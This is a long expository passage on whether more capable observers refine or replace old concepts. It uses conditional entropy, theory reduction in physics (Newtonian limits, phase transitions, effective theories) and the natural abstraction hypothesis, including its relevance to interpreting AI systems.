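# Do more capable observers refine or replace existing abstractions?

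## What it means to refine or replace an abstraction

As people learn more about the world, they keep some concepts and drop others. Engineers still calculate with Newton's mechanics a century after Einstein, because relativity gives almost the same answers for anything that moves slowly compared with light. Chemists dropped phlogiston, the substance that many in the eighteenth century believed burning bodies gave off. Philosophers of science study how a theory relates to its successor, and psychologists study similar changes in children and in experts. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now ask whether people's concepts could still be found inside a trained network that predicts the world much better than its makers do.

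### Terms

An *observer* here is anything that predicts its surroundings from limited information, such as a person, a scientific community or a trained network. Its *world model* is the internal description it uses to make predictions, and its *ontology* is the set of objects, properties and variables in that description. An *abstraction* is a summary that keeps some distinctions between states of the world and discards the rest. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) gives the example of a gear. A gear consists of a huge number of vibrating atoms, but anyone who wants to predict the gearbox needs only one number, the gear's angle of rotation.

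A change to an observer's ontology is a *refinement* if it adds distinctions and the old ones are still functions of the new, exactly or approximately. It is a *replacement* if nobody could recover the old distinctions from the new concepts, because the new concepts either cut across those distinctions or have no counterpart for them.

A separate question is whether the old concept referred to anything real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, an entry on the view that some everyday mental states do not exist, uses a distinction that the philosopher Steven Savitt drew in 1974 between conservative and radical theory change. When physicists identified light with a form of electromagnetic radiation, the change was conservative, because they corrected many beliefs about light but never concluded that it did not exist. Demons, once used to explain what we now call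 schizophrenia and Tourette's syndrome, are an example of radical change, since nothing in modern accounts of these conditions resembles a malevolent spirit. *Elimination* is replacement of this radical kind, in which people judge that the old concept refers to nothing.

A science can also drop a concept that still refers to real things. "Weed" refers to real plants, but which plants count depends on what the gardener wants, and the category cuts across botanical kinds, so botanists have no use for it. Paul Griffiths argued in 1997 that "emotion" has the same problem because it groups together automatic reactions such as fear, slower states such as jealousy or shame, and social constructions. He thought it almost certain that quite different mechanisms produce them. On his view, psychologists could give up the category and still hold that people are sometimes afraid. Finally, in *coexistence*,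 an observer acquires the new concept and keeps using the old one, as a botanist who gardens might use botanical kinds for research and "weed" in the garden.

### A world with four states

Suppose the world is in one of four equally likely states, a, b, c and d, and an observer has a single concept, which separates {a, b} from {c, d}. The observer then starts sorting the states in a new way. If we know only a state's new label, how uncertain are we about its old one?

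*Conditional entropy* answers in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For each new label, take the uncertainty that remains about the old label; then average over the new labels, weighting each by how often it occurs. In symbols,

H(old | new) = −Σ P(old, new) log₂ P(old | new),

with the sum running over all pairs of an old and a new label. A value of zero means that the new label settles the old one every time. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use the quantity in the same way: they treat one variable as approximately a function of another, to within an error ε, when its conditional entropy given the other is at most ε.

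| New scheme | Bits left open about the old concept | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| {a}, {b}, {c, d} | 0 | refinement |
| {a, c}, {b, d} | 1 | replacement: the new groups cut across the old |
| {a}, {b, c}, {d} | 0.5 | partial loss |
| {a, b, c, d} | 1 | replacement: the old distinction has no counterpart |
| {a}, {b}, {c}, {d} | 0 | refinement into a complete description |

The first scheme splits one old group and leaves the other alone, so each new label falls under exactly one old label. Under the second scheme, an observer who reads "{a, c}" cannot tell a from c, which belong to different old groups. The new label therefore leaves the full bit of uncertainty about the old one.

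The third scheme has more labels than the old concept but still loses half a bit, because half of all cases fall in the middle group, where the two old labels are equally likely. So an observer can gain distinctions without refining the ones it had. The fourth scheme, which distinguishes nothing, loses the same 1 bit as the cross-cutting one, so the size of the loss doesn't show its cause.

Whether an old concept can be recovered also depends on how often each state occurs. Suppose a and d each occur 49 per cent of the time, and b and c 1 per cent each. The cross-cutting scheme now leaves only about 0.14 bits of uncertainty, since "{a, c}" nearly always means a. An old concept may therefore be recoverable in one environment and lost in another, even if neither scheme changes. Recovery in physics is often similarly conditional. Batterman (1995), in *Theories between theories*, describes the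 sense of reduction common among scientists, in which a newer, more refined theory reduces to an older, coarser one as some small quantity tends to zero. For relativity and Newtonian mechanics, that quantity is (v/c)², the square of the ratio of a body's speed to the speed of light.

### Three senses of survival

A conditional entropy of zero means that the new description *fixes* the old concept. On its own, this is a weak kind of survival, because the complete description in the last row of the table also fixes the rival {a, c}, {b, d} and every other way of sorting four states into groups, fifteen in all. The problem is more extreme in larger worlds. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview, Wentworth put the number of possible apple-classifiers for a one-megabyte image at about two to the power of two to the million, and the pixels fix the output of every one.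 A full physical description of the solar system would likewise fix the location of an object his interviewer, Daniel Filan, brought up, which philosophers make out of a random bit of Jupiter, a random bit of Mars and a random bit of someone's hat.

Whether an old distinction can be recovered from a new description is informative when the new description is a summary, because a summary discards information and may have discarded that distinction. The answer also depends on what the description covers. A complete description of the plants in a garden would not determine which are weeds, but one that also covered the gardener might.

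A second and stronger sense is that the observer still *represents and uses* the concept. Wentworth's interview includes a case where the first sense holds but this one fails. A system could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt it on the way out, and behave optimally even though everything in the middle looks like total noise. Decryption loses nothing, so the conditional entropy stays at zero, but anyone searching the middle for a part that represents apples would find none. Words like "germ" raise the reverse worry. Specialists who speak of particular infectious agents could translate the old word whenever they liked, but they mostly have no occasion to.

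Researchers can test whether a network represents a known category. *Asking without Telling* (2020) extracted categories from the representations of ELMo and BERT, two older language networks, and compared them with categories already known. It found a category for people in ELMo, a category for dates in BERT, and a separation between small and large numbers in both. Such a match is strong evidence that the known category, or something close to it, is a salient feature of the representation. The test has high specificity but low power, so a category it fails to find may still be there. The test also doesn't show whether the network uses the category. To find that out, an experimenter has to alter the feature and see whether the network's predictions change.

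In the third sense, the new description *explains* why the old concept worked as well as it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* describes the usual interest in such cases as how far a successor "goes beyond" its predecessor, both descriptively and explanatorily. Relativity goes beyond Newton's theory in both ways, since it shows how the older theory's error grows with speed and hence where that theory can be trusted. But a new description can explain an old concept's success without keeping the concept. A medical theory that includes no demons might explain why exorcism sometimes seemed to help, say because the episode would have passed anyway. Conversely, a network might rely on an old category without containing any explanation of why it works.

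### Ways of becoming more capable

"More capable" covers several changes, and they need not have the same effect on old concepts.

More *data* sharpens estimates and brings in rare cases. In the earlier lopsided world, where b and c each occur 1 per cent of the time, an observer that has seen twenty states has about a two in three chance of having met neither. If so, its experience can't distinguish the old concept from the cross-cutting one. After a few thousand observations the two are plainly different, and the observer has to decide which one it had been using.

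More *memory* lets an observer keep finer summaries. Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely beforehand. An observer with very little memory might keep only the median of a batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. An observer with ten bits can store the number of heads, since there are only 1,001 possible counts. The count determines the median, so it refines the coarser summary. Memory also determines whether a new concept replaces an old one. In the four-state world, an observer with one bit must choose between the old concept and the cross-cutting scheme, so it can adopt the new one only by replacing the old. With two bits it can hold both, and the two labels together identify the state exactly.

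More *computation* gives an observer a wider choice of summaries, but no new information about the world, because its data already fix whatever it can compute from them. It may replace a rule of thumb with a detailed simulation, or find a pattern that once took too much computation to look for. But Wentworth's 2021 post describes balls bouncing in a box, where chaos magnifies the slightest uncertainty about their starting positions until only the conserved quantities remain predictable. Energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box then summarise everything useful for long-range prediction, even for an observer with a faster computer.

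New *instruments* do change what there is to summarise. An infrared camera records differences that can't be recovered from ordinary photographs, and measuring the balls more precisely would let an observer predict their motion for longer before chaos makes it unpredictable. In practice, capacity and data tend to grow together. If a large network also saw more data than a small one, comparing the two cannot by itself show which difference changed the concepts.

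### The natural abstraction hypothesis and AI

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the conjecture that many kinds of mind in the same environment converge on roughly the same abstractions. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides it into three claims. The first is that for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system contains all the information that matters far away from it. The second is that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. The third is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same abstractions. Wentworth regarded the first two claims as empirical and the third as more mathematical, to be established by theorems with experiments as a guide. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the hypothesis.

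The hypothesis that different minds arrive at "approximately the same" concepts depends on whether a mind refines or replaces its concepts as it improves. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, illustrates the hypothesis with human-sized aliens on an Earth-like planet, who would arrive at Newtonian physics, or perhaps at general relativity if they were more sophisticated. But people who had only Newtonian physics and aliens who had only general relativity would share concepts only to the extent that general relativity refines Newtonian physics.

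The question matters in practice for AI because people care about abstract things, such as trees, cars and other humans (Wentworth's examples), rather than the quantum states that make them up. If a powerful system's world model contains these concepts, its makers can hope to locate them, use them to read its plans, and perhaps use them to specify its goals. AISafety.info concludes that no fundamental barrier would then prevent researchers from interpreting the internal workings of even a superintelligent system. A reader's comment on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that human abstractions can be useful without being unique, and that alignment becomes much easier only if the AI uses the same ones. The commenter believed only that human abstractions are useful, but remained optimistic because a system with enough abstractions would probably have the human ones among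 them.

As in the lopsided four-state world, a concept in the system might agree with a human one in nearly every ordinary case and still cut across it. As long as the exceptions stay rare, a test on ordinary cases will detect almost no mismatch. But a system that acts on the world can make the exceptions common, and once all four states are equally frequent, its concept gives no information about the human one.

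### What could count as evidence

Good predictions cannot show whether an observer has refined or replaced an abstraction, because two models can make exactly the same testable predictions with radically different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell begin from this point, which the philosopher W. V. Quine made popular. Other evidence is needed, and different kinds bear on different senses in which an abstraction can survive.

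A derivation in physics can show that a new theory determines an old quantity, and with what error. Arguments about meaning can then help decide whether the recovered quantity is the old concept or only shares its name. Theorems can guarantee that an old abstraction is recoverable for every observer that satisfies their assumptions, but they don't establish which real observers do. The history of science records which concepts communities kept and which they gave up, but all those communities consisted of humans with much the same brains. Experiments with children and experts can show that an old concept still influences someone who has learned a better one, which no derivation could reveal. Neural networks offer the most control, since an experimenter can vary data and size separately and then examine the network's internal workings.

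AISafety.info judges the results from humans, some animals and existing AI systems consistent with the hypothesis, but notes that there are no data on generally superhuman systems, which are the most important case for AI. The closest substitutes are systems that outperform people in a single domain, such as a board game, where researchers can check whether the concepts of human experts are still present in the stronger player.

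## Derivations in physics: how an old theory is recovered from its successor

Physicists usually have equations for both the old theory and the new one, so they can check whether the old one follows from the new. Philosophers call such a derivation, when it succeeds, a *reduction*. The older or higher-level theory is the *reduced* theory, and the newer or lower-level one is the *reducing* theory.

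### Nagel's model

The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the standard account of reduction in 1949 and developed it in *The Structure of Science* (1961). On his account, one theory reduces to another if its laws follow logically from the other's laws and some auxiliary assumptions. Nagel called this condition *derivability*. But the old theory may use a term that the new one lacks, and a derivation of this kind can't introduce a term missing from its premises. It then needs a *bridge law*, a statement that links the old term to terms of the new theory. Nagel called the requirement that such terms be linked *connectability*.

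His main example was the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, which relates the pressure p, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas, with R a constant. Newtonian mechanics describes a gas as a collection of molecules and has no term for temperature. Rosaler (2013), in *Theory Reduction in Physics*, sets out the derivation. Suppose that N hard molecules are spread evenly through the container and move equally in all directions. Newton's laws then give

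pV = ⅔ N⟨KE⟩,

where ⟨KE⟩ is the molecules' average kinetic energy. Since nR equals N times Boltzmann's constant k, the gas law follows if we add the bridge law

T = ⅔ ⟨KE⟩ / k.

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this makes the average energy about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule.

The bridge law makes temperature a function of the molecules' motion, so a full description of that motion determines the temperature. The reverse doesn't hold, because an enormous number of molecular arrangements share one temperature. Nagel thought that a non-trivial bridge law is a scientific hypothesis, which experiments can support or undermine. The philosopher Kenneth Schaffner similarly argued that biologists needed difficult laboratory work, not an analysis of what "gene" means, to find out that genes are DNA.

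The gas example is tidier than most. Even in a gas, the assumptions about the molecules hold only approximately. As Franklin (2026) points out in *Against Rigour*, the link between temperature and average kinetic energy also fails for solids, so it can't be the bridge law for temperature in general. And thermodynamics contains much more than the gas law. Under its second law, the entropy of an isolated system never decreases, whereas in statistical mechanics, the theory of large collections of particles, a decrease is possible but extremely improbable. Dizadji-Bahmani (2012) examined two derivations of the second law, one from classical and one from quantum statistical mechanics, and judged both partially successful.

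### When the old theory is strictly false

A valid deduction from true premises can't have a false conclusion, which is a problem for Nagel because new theories usually contradict the theories they are supposed to recover. Under Galileo's law, a body falling near the Earth's surface has constant acceleration. In Newton's theory, the acceleration is inversely proportional to the square of the distance from the Earth's centre. At height h it is lower than at the surface by a fraction of about 2h/R, where R is the Earth's radius of 6,371 kilometres. One kilometre up, the difference is about 0.03 per cent. Without air, a stone dropped from that height would take 14.3 seconds to land, about two thousandths of a second longer than Galileo's law predicts from the acceleration at the surface.

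The discrepancy is tiny but still a contradiction, so Galileo's law does not follow from Newton's theory. Paul Feyerabend, Lawrence Sklar and Schaffner made this objection in the 1960s. Nagel replied in 1970 that the auxiliary assumptions can include approximations.

Schaffner's repair, from 1967, was to derive a *corrected* version of the old theory from the new one, rather than the old theory itself. The corrected version should predict more accurately, show why the old theory was wrong and explain why it worked as well as it did. It must also be "strongly analogous" to the original. For falling bodies, the corrected law gives the acceleration at height h as about g(1 − 2h/R), where g is the acceleration at the Earth's surface and R is the Earth's radius. If we ignore 2h/R, we get Galileo's law.

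In *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?* (2010), Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann defended a revised form of this proposal, the generalised Nagel-Schaffner model. Rosaler describes it as a procedure that starts within the new theory. For the gas, physicists first derive pV ≈ ⅔ N⟨KE⟩ using only the vocabulary of mechanics. They then use the bridge law to replace kinetic energy with temperature, which gives pV ≈ nRT. The reduction succeeds if this result is close enough to the original gas law. Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues argue that the supposed difficulties with Nagel's approach either disappear on closer inspection or are substantive philosophical questions rather than decisive objections.

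But it is unclear how close the match has to be. Sahotra Sarkar complained in 1998 that "strong analogy" is too vague to define reduction, and Rosaler asks which quantities have to agree and in what contexts. For the falling stone, we can express the closeness as a number, but it is much harder to say when two *concepts* are strongly analogous.

Comparing only predictions doesn't avoid the difficulty either. John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim tried this in 1956. They required the new theory to explain every observation that the old one explained, and to predict more from less data, but they required no link between the two theories' structures. Patricia Palacios notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that, by their standard, the oxygen theory of combustion reduces the phlogiston theory, even though chemists overthrew the latter. So a new theory can recover an old theory's predictions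 without recovering its concepts. We need a structural link to use the new theory to explain why the old one succeeded and to say when we can still rely on it.

### Nickles's two concepts and the Churchlands' continuum

Thomas Nickles argued in 1973 that "reduction" covers two relations with different purposes. Nagel's model suits theories that describe the same phenomena at different levels, such as thermodynamics and molecular mechanics, and is used to explain one in terms of the other. The second relation usually holds between a theory and its historical successor, where physicists recover the old equations by applying limits and approximations to the new ones. This justifies the old theory's past success and guides people building a new theory by showing them which results it has to reproduce. Philosophers say that Newtonian mechanics reduces to relativity, whereas physicists say the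 reverse, though both agree that relativity is more accurate.

The two relations can be combined. Nickles suggested that a limit could sometimes make Schaffner's "strong analogy" precise. In those cases, the corrected version of the old theory follows deductively from the new theory and approaches the original as some quantity becomes small.

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland treated the resemblance between old and new theories as a matter of degree. On their view, we construct the nearest counterpart of the old theory that the new one allows, then see how well it matches the original. If the match is very good, people keep the old concepts and identify them with new ones, as they did with light and electromagnetic waves. They eliminate the old concepts if the match is very poor, as they did with phlogiston. In cases between these extremes, they revise the old concepts to varying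 degrees. Ronald Endicott objected that this family of accounts, often called the "New Wave", fails to separate genuine reduction from replacement.

Endicott's objection is strong if we use a reduction to decide whether the old concept referred to anything, because resemblance comes in degrees, while a thing either exists or doesn't. It is weaker against the idea that recoverability is a continuum, since a scheme in the four-state world could lose none, half or all of the old distinction. But a theory that is slightly wrong everywhere could get the same overall score as one that is exactly right in most situations and useless in the rest, and people would have good reason to treat the two differently.

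### The Newtonian limit

Newtonian mechanics and special relativity provide the clearest example of recovery by approximation. Many relativistic formulas contain the *Lorentz factor*, γ, which depends on a body's speed v and the speed of light c:

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) = 1 + ½(v/c)² + ⅜(v/c)⁴ + 5/16 (v/c)⁶ + …

When v is much smaller than c, each term in the series is far smaller than the one before it. The relativistic formula for the kinetic energy of a body of mass m is (γ − 1)mc². If we put the series into this formula, the 1 cancels and we get

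kinetic energy = ½mv² + ⅜mv⁴/c² + …

The first term is Newton's formula, and the rest are corrections. Expanding the relativistic formula for momentum, γmv, likewise gives Newton's mv plus a first correction of ½mv³/c². The table shows how far Newton's values fall short of the relativistic ones.

| Speed | Lorentz factor | Shortfall in momentum | Shortfall in kinetic energy | Kinetic energy with one correction |
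|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/s (the Earth in its orbit) | 1.000000005 | 0.0000005% | 0.00000075% | negligible |
| 0.1c | 1.0050 | 0.5% | 0.75% | 0.006% |
| 0.5c | 1.1547 | 13% | 19% | 4% |

At the Earth's orbital speed, the error in Newton's kinetic energy is less than one part in a hundred million. At half the speed of light it is almost a fifth, and the first relativistic correction removes most of it. At the same speed, the errors in momentum and kinetic energy differ, so how well relativity recovers Newton's theory depends partly on which quantity we compare.

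This derivation does what Schaffner wanted, since it corrects Newton's formula and explains why the formula worked so well for slow bodies.

However, Rosaler concludes that calling Newton's theory a limit of relativity really means that it approximates relativity in a particular domain, that of systems in which v/c is much less than 1. In that domain the ratio of relativistic to Newtonian kinetic energy is close to 1, even though both energies may be small. We shouldn't take the word "limit" too literally. Rosaler notes that if v actually goes to zero, so does the kinetic energy, leaving a theory in which nothing moves. Letting c go to infinity avoids this, but c is a constant of nature, so no real system gets closer to that limit than any other.

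Time is harder to recover than energy. In Newton's theory, the time between two events is the same for every observer, while in relativity it depends on the observer's motion. If two events happen at the same place in a laboratory, an observer moving past at speed v measures a time longer by the factor γ. At 30 km/s, the difference is about 0.16 seconds per year. Relativity therefore has no single quantity that matches Newton's time for all observers, but it explains why slow-moving observers agree so closely that they would believe there is one. Whether "time" or "mass" keeps its old meaning after such a change is a separate dispute.

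### From general relativity to Newtonian gravity

In Newton's theory, gravity is a force that masses exert on one another. In general relativity there is no such force, and freely falling bodies follow the straightest possible paths through curved spacetime. When gravity is weak and everything moves slowly, the equation for these paths is approximately Newton's law of acceleration. The two theories therefore predict nearly the same motion in the solar system, even though they describe its cause differently.

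Physics textbooks often present the reduction of general relativity to Newtonian gravity as another simple limit. Fletcher (2019), in *On the reduction of general relativity to Newtonian gravitation*, argues that earlier accounts either were not general or rigorous enough, or did not clearly explain why Newtonian gravity had succeeded. For kinetic energy we compared two numbers, but here we have to compare whole spacetimes, so we need to define when one is close to another. Building on work by the physicist Jürgen Ehlers, Fletcher does this with a *topology* on the collection of all spacetimes, a mathematical structure that determines which sequences of spacetimes count as approaching a given one. There is more than one reasonable topology, and each corresponds to a broader or narrower class of observable quantities that the Newtonian description has to get approximately right.

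How accurate Newton's theory is depends on what it is used to predict, as Mercury's orbit shows. The planet moves at about 47 km/s, so (v/c)² is only about 25 billionths, and the theory predicts its acceleration at any moment extremely well. But the small errors build up. Over a century, the orbit's long axis turns 43 arcseconds further than the theory predicts, a discrepancy that nineteenth-century astronomers had already noticed.

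The recovery may also depend on the overall shape of space. Vigneron (2022), in *Non-relativistic regime and topology*, argues that Einstein's equation has a non-relativistic limit only if space has a Euclidean topology, which a closed, sphere-like universe would not have. If so, we can't assume that a Newtonian description of the universe as a whole exists, though calculations about falling stones or planets would be unaffected.

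### Singular limits and phase transitions

In some cases the new theory's behaviour doesn't approach the old theory's smoothly. Robert Batterman's earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference using two quadratic equations with a small number ε. The equation x² + x − 9ε = 0 has two solutions, which move smoothly towards 0 and −1 as ε shrinks. Those are also the solutions when ε is zero, so this is a *regular* limit. The equation εx² + x − 9 = 0 also has two solutions whenever ε is positive. They are about 8.3 and −108 when ε is 0.01, and about 8.9 and −1,009 when ε is 0.001. As ε shrinks, one approaches 9 and the other goes to minus infinity, so only one solution is left at ε = 0. This is a *singular* limit, because the behaviour at the limit differs in kind from the behaviour anywhere near it.

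Newtonian mechanics is a regular limit of relativity. Batterman argues that most limits between theories are singular, and that reduction fails in those cases. His best-known example is the *phase transition*, a sudden change of state such as boiling.

In thermodynamics, a phase transition of this kind is a point where a derivative of the *free energy*, a function from which physicists calculate a system's thermal properties, jumps from one value to another. Statistical mechanics calculates the free energy from a sum over all the states that the system's N particles can be in. For any finite N, however large, the result is a smooth function. A jump can appear only in the *thermodynamic limit*, where the number of particles and the volume both go to infinity while the density stays fixed. But the water in a kettle boils even though it has a finite number of molecules. Batterman concludes that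 the theory of finite collections of molecules doesn't contain the thermodynamic concept of a phase transition.

Jeremy Butterfield replied in 2011 that we should look at what happens *before* the limit. In a ferromagnet, a material such as iron, the atoms act like small magnets that tend to line up with one another. When an external magnetic field reverses direction, they flip. In the simplest case, where N atoms with magnetic strength μ always flip together, the average magnetisation at temperature T is proportional to

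tanh(NμH/kT),

where H is the strength of the external field. The tanh function is smooth, and it runs from −1 to +1. With ten times as many atoms, the change from one direction to the other takes place within a tenth of the range of field strengths. For a visible piece of iron, with something like 10²² atoms, the curve would be so steep that nobody could tell it from a jump. Sorin Bangu, who defends Batterman's position in other respects, accepts that no measurement could distinguish a true discontinuity from an arbitrarily steep slope.

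Palacios and several others defend similar views, in which the infinite system approximates a large finite one. I think this reply succeeds against the claim that finite physics cannot account for the abruptness we observe, but it does so by revising the old concept. Thermodynamics defines a phase transition by a discontinuity that no finite system has. Statistical mechanics instead recovers a very rapid change, which is Schaffner's corrected version of the concept.

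Butterfield also presents his account as a Nagelian reduction, with a bridge law that links the thermodynamic free energy to the infinite limit of the statistical one. Franklin considers this step unhelpful because a bridge law that contains an infinite system won't persuade someone who doubts that we may appeal to one. He thinks the explanation comes from showing how finite systems behave and why the exact number of particles stops mattering, which physicists have to do case by case. This is easier for the magnet than for boiling water, where more remains to be shown.

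A further problem is how a symmetrical state leads to an asymmetrical one. A hot magnet has no preferred direction, but when it cools it ends up magnetised in one direction, and a steep curve doesn't explain how this happens. David Wallace suggested in 2018 that this may be an instance of the *measurement problem* in quantum mechanics, the problem of how a quantum state that includes several possible outcomes leads to the one we see. Franklin finds the suggestion promising, and thinks philosophers overlooked it because they were arguing about whether phase transitions fit Nagel's model.

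### Reduction one system at a time

Taking a limit does little by itself to show how classical mechanics follows from quantum mechanics. Stated carefully, a system behaves classically when Planck's constant, ħ, is small compared with the system's *action*, a quantity that grows with its energy and the timescale involved. Physicists often say instead that quantum mechanics becomes classical as ħ goes to zero. But ħ is a constant of nature, and setting it to zero in the Schrödinger equation, which governs how quantum states change, gives nonsense rather than Newton's laws.

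Even this isn't sufficient. Experimenters have observed interference, a characteristic quantum effect, in molecules more than 25,000 times as heavy as a hydrogen atom. According to Franklin, *decoherence* explains classical behaviour in a particular case. In this process, a system's interactions with its surroundings suppress interference. How quickly this happens depends on the system and its surroundings.

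Rosaler therefore proposes that physicists reduce models of particular systems, and whole theories only piece by piece. His criterion applies to models that specify a system's state and how it changes. Suppose we have a detailed model and a coarser one. A *bridge map* takes each detailed state to a coarse state. We can then predict the coarse state at a later time in two ways:

- run the detailed model forward, then apply the bridge map
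- apply the bridge map first, then run the coarse model forward

The coarse model reduces to the detailed one only if the two results stay within a chosen margin of error for some range of starting states and some length of time. Rosaler also requires the bridge map to respect the models' symmetries so that, for example, rotating the detailed state rotates the coarse state in the same way.

His example is a single particle. In quantum mechanics its state is a wave spread over space, while classical mechanics gives it one position and one momentum. The bridge map takes the wave to its average position and average momentum. By Ehrenfest's theorem, a standard result in quantum mechanics, the average momentum changes at a rate equal to the *average force* over the wave. Under Newton's law, that rate would equal the *force at the average position*. These two forces are nearly equal if the wave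 is so narrow that the force hardly varies across it.

For instance, suppose that the force grows with the cube of the distance from some point, and that the wave is symmetrical, with a standard deviation equal to a tenth of its average distance from that point. The average force is then 3 per cent stronger than the force at the average position. If the standard deviation grows to three tenths of that distance, the difference rises to 27 per cent. Waves spread over time, more slowly for heavy bodies and faster in chaotic systems, so the classical description eventually fails unless something keeps the wave narrow. Rosaler says that this simple model leaves out decoherence, which a realistic treatment has to include.

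A bridge map of this sort is an abstraction that keeps the wave's average position and momentum and discards the rest. Rosaler's test also requires the old variables, once calculated from the new description, to obey the old laws, which the conditional entropy H(old | new) doesn't measure. The quantum state always fixes the average position, even for a wave spread across a room, so the entropy is zero. But the average position behaves like the position of a classical particle only when the wave is narrow.

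Benjamin Feintzeig objects that Rosaler's approach shows only that the theories agree about observations, while a scientific realist, who thinks successful theories describe the world's structure, needs continuity between the theories themselves. Feintzeig gives a general mathematical derivation in which the algebra of quantum quantities approaches that of classical ones as ħ goes to zero. Franklin accepts that this may reveal a shared structure, but replies that it can't be used to determine which real systems behave classically. That seems right to me, and it means the two approaches answer different questions.

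### One concept, many mechanisms

Another objection to Nagel is that one high-level property can arise from many low-level ones, which philosophers call *multiple realizability*. Hilary Putnam's 1967 example was pain, which humans and octopuses may both feel although their brains are very different. Jerry Fodor and others argued that, if so, no bridge law can identify pain with a single property of nervous systems. Sklar made the same point about temperature.

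This is a problem for a simple bridge law, but not for recoverability. Even if one formula gives the temperature of a gas and another gives that of a solid, the full microscopic description still fixes the temperature in both cases. Philosophers say that a high-level property *supervenes* on low-level ones if two things can't differ in the first without also differing in the second. In other words, the low-level description leaves no uncertainty about the high-level property.

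Even when the low-level facts fix a high-level property, so that the property supervenes on them, there may be no manageable formula for working it out. Under certain assumptions, a theorem in logic guarantees that whatever supervenes also has an explicit definition in the low-level vocabulary. But Geoffrey Hellman and Frank Thompson questioned whether these assumptions are plausible, and gave thermodynamics and statistical mechanics as an example of supervenience without reduction.

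David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim suggested identifying a high-level property by the role it plays, then finding what plays that role in each kind of system. *Marrying the Merits of Nagelian Reduction and Functional Reduction* (Esfeld, Sachse and Soom, 2011) argues that these local reductions, even taken together, don't reduce the theory, and tries to combine them with Nagel's approach.

Sometimes the system doesn't even have a part that a bridge law could refer to. Physicists describe the vibrations of a crystal in terms of *phonons*, which behave in many ways like particles, and calculate how much heat some solids can store at low temperatures by treating each solid as a gas of phonons. Each phonon is a vibration of the whole crystal, so it doesn't correspond to any particular atom or group of atoms. Franklin argues that physicists have a sound derivation of phonons from atoms, and therefore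 a reduction, but no bridge laws. If he is right, someone who looked for phonons by examining the atoms one at a time would wrongly conclude that phonons had been lost in the atomic description.

Explaining why different mechanisms produce the same behaviour is harder. Near certain phase transitions, some fluids and magnets follow the same mathematical laws, even though their molecules have little in common. Physicists call this *universality* and explain it with *renormalization*. They average over small groups of particles, rewrite the theory in terms of the averages, and repeat this at larger and larger scales. Most of the differences between the materials shrink with each step, until the fluid and the magnet have nearly the same description. Batterman and Margaret Morrison argue that this explanation needs infinite systems, because only in those does the process have a well-defined endpoint.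 Their critics reply, much as Butterfield did about magnets, that large finite systems come close enough to show the same behaviour.

### Why coarse theories can ignore fine detail

Renormalization also helps explain why people could find good coarse theories before they knew what the world was made of. Nineteenth-century engineers designed bridges with equations for elastic solids that hardly referred to atoms. The atomic structure of steel affects those equations only through a few numbers, such as stiffness, which the engineers could measure. A theory of this kind, called an *effective theory*, captures what matters within some range of sizes or energies and represents everything finer through a small number of constants.

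The weak nuclear force provides a worked example from particle physics. In the 1930s Enrico Fermi described beta decay, a form of radioactivity, as an interaction in which four particles meet at a single point. He needed one constant for its strength. Physicists later found that the particles exchange a heavy particle, the W boson, whose mass M is about 80 GeV (a unit of energy that particle physicists also use for mass). The exchange contributes a factor that depends on the energy and momentum transferred, q:

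1/(M² − q²) = (1/M²)(1 + q²/M² + …)

When q is much smaller than M, only the 1/M² term matters, and the interaction appears to happen at a single point. In the decay of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, the corrections to this approximation are at most about two parts in a million. Fermi's constant combines the mass of the W boson with the strength of its interactions, so different combinations of mass and strength would give the same constant. Physicists can therefore calculate the constant from the new theory, but they could not have worked out the W boson's mass from the constant alone.

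This makes coarse concepts stable. If physicists replaced the W boson with a deeper account, Fermi's description would still work at low energies as long as the new account gave the same constant. Many physicists regard even the Standard Model, today's theory of the known elementary particles, as an effective theory of something unknown. They expect its successor to recover its results at familiar energies, but nobody can say which of the Standard Model's concepts will be part of the new theory.

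Philosophers disagree about what this means for reduction. Tian Yu Cao and Silvan Schweber argued in 1993 that nature consists of largely independent levels, each with its own entities and laws. They relied on the *decoupling theorem*, according to which high-energy physics has negligible effects on low-energy physics, and on the fact that physicists usually need experimental results to get from the finer theory to the coarser one. Stephan Hartmann replied that the theorem holds only under restrictive conditions, and that bridge laws and deductions do connect many effective theories. Elena Castellani thinks the derivations are possible in principle, and that we need experimental results only because we lack a complete theory at the shortest distances. Jonathan Bain is more doubtful, because the two theories may differ so much in their equations and variables that they describe different kinds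 of things. Rivat and Grinbaum answer that Nagel's model never required the theories to look alike, and that it allows approximations and experimental input. Their answer defends the reduction but leaves open Bain's point that the entities may differ.

Insensitivity to fine detail also has limits within physics. Fermi's approximation gets worse as q approaches M, and at high enough energies colliders produce W bosons, which his theory does not include. Some quantities depend on heavy particles even at low energies. In the Standard Model, the calculated mass of the Higgs boson would depend strongly on any much heavier particles that interacted with it, which is one reason physicists discuss whether the theory is "natural".

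Fine detail can also matter at everyday scales. Whether a crack in silicon advances depends on individual bonds breaking at its tip, which the equations for elastic solids can't describe. Materials scientists therefore combine models, using quantum or atomic calculations near the tip and the nineteenth-century elastic equations further away, where their assumptions still hold.

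## Arguments from meaning: whether old terms keep their sense and reference

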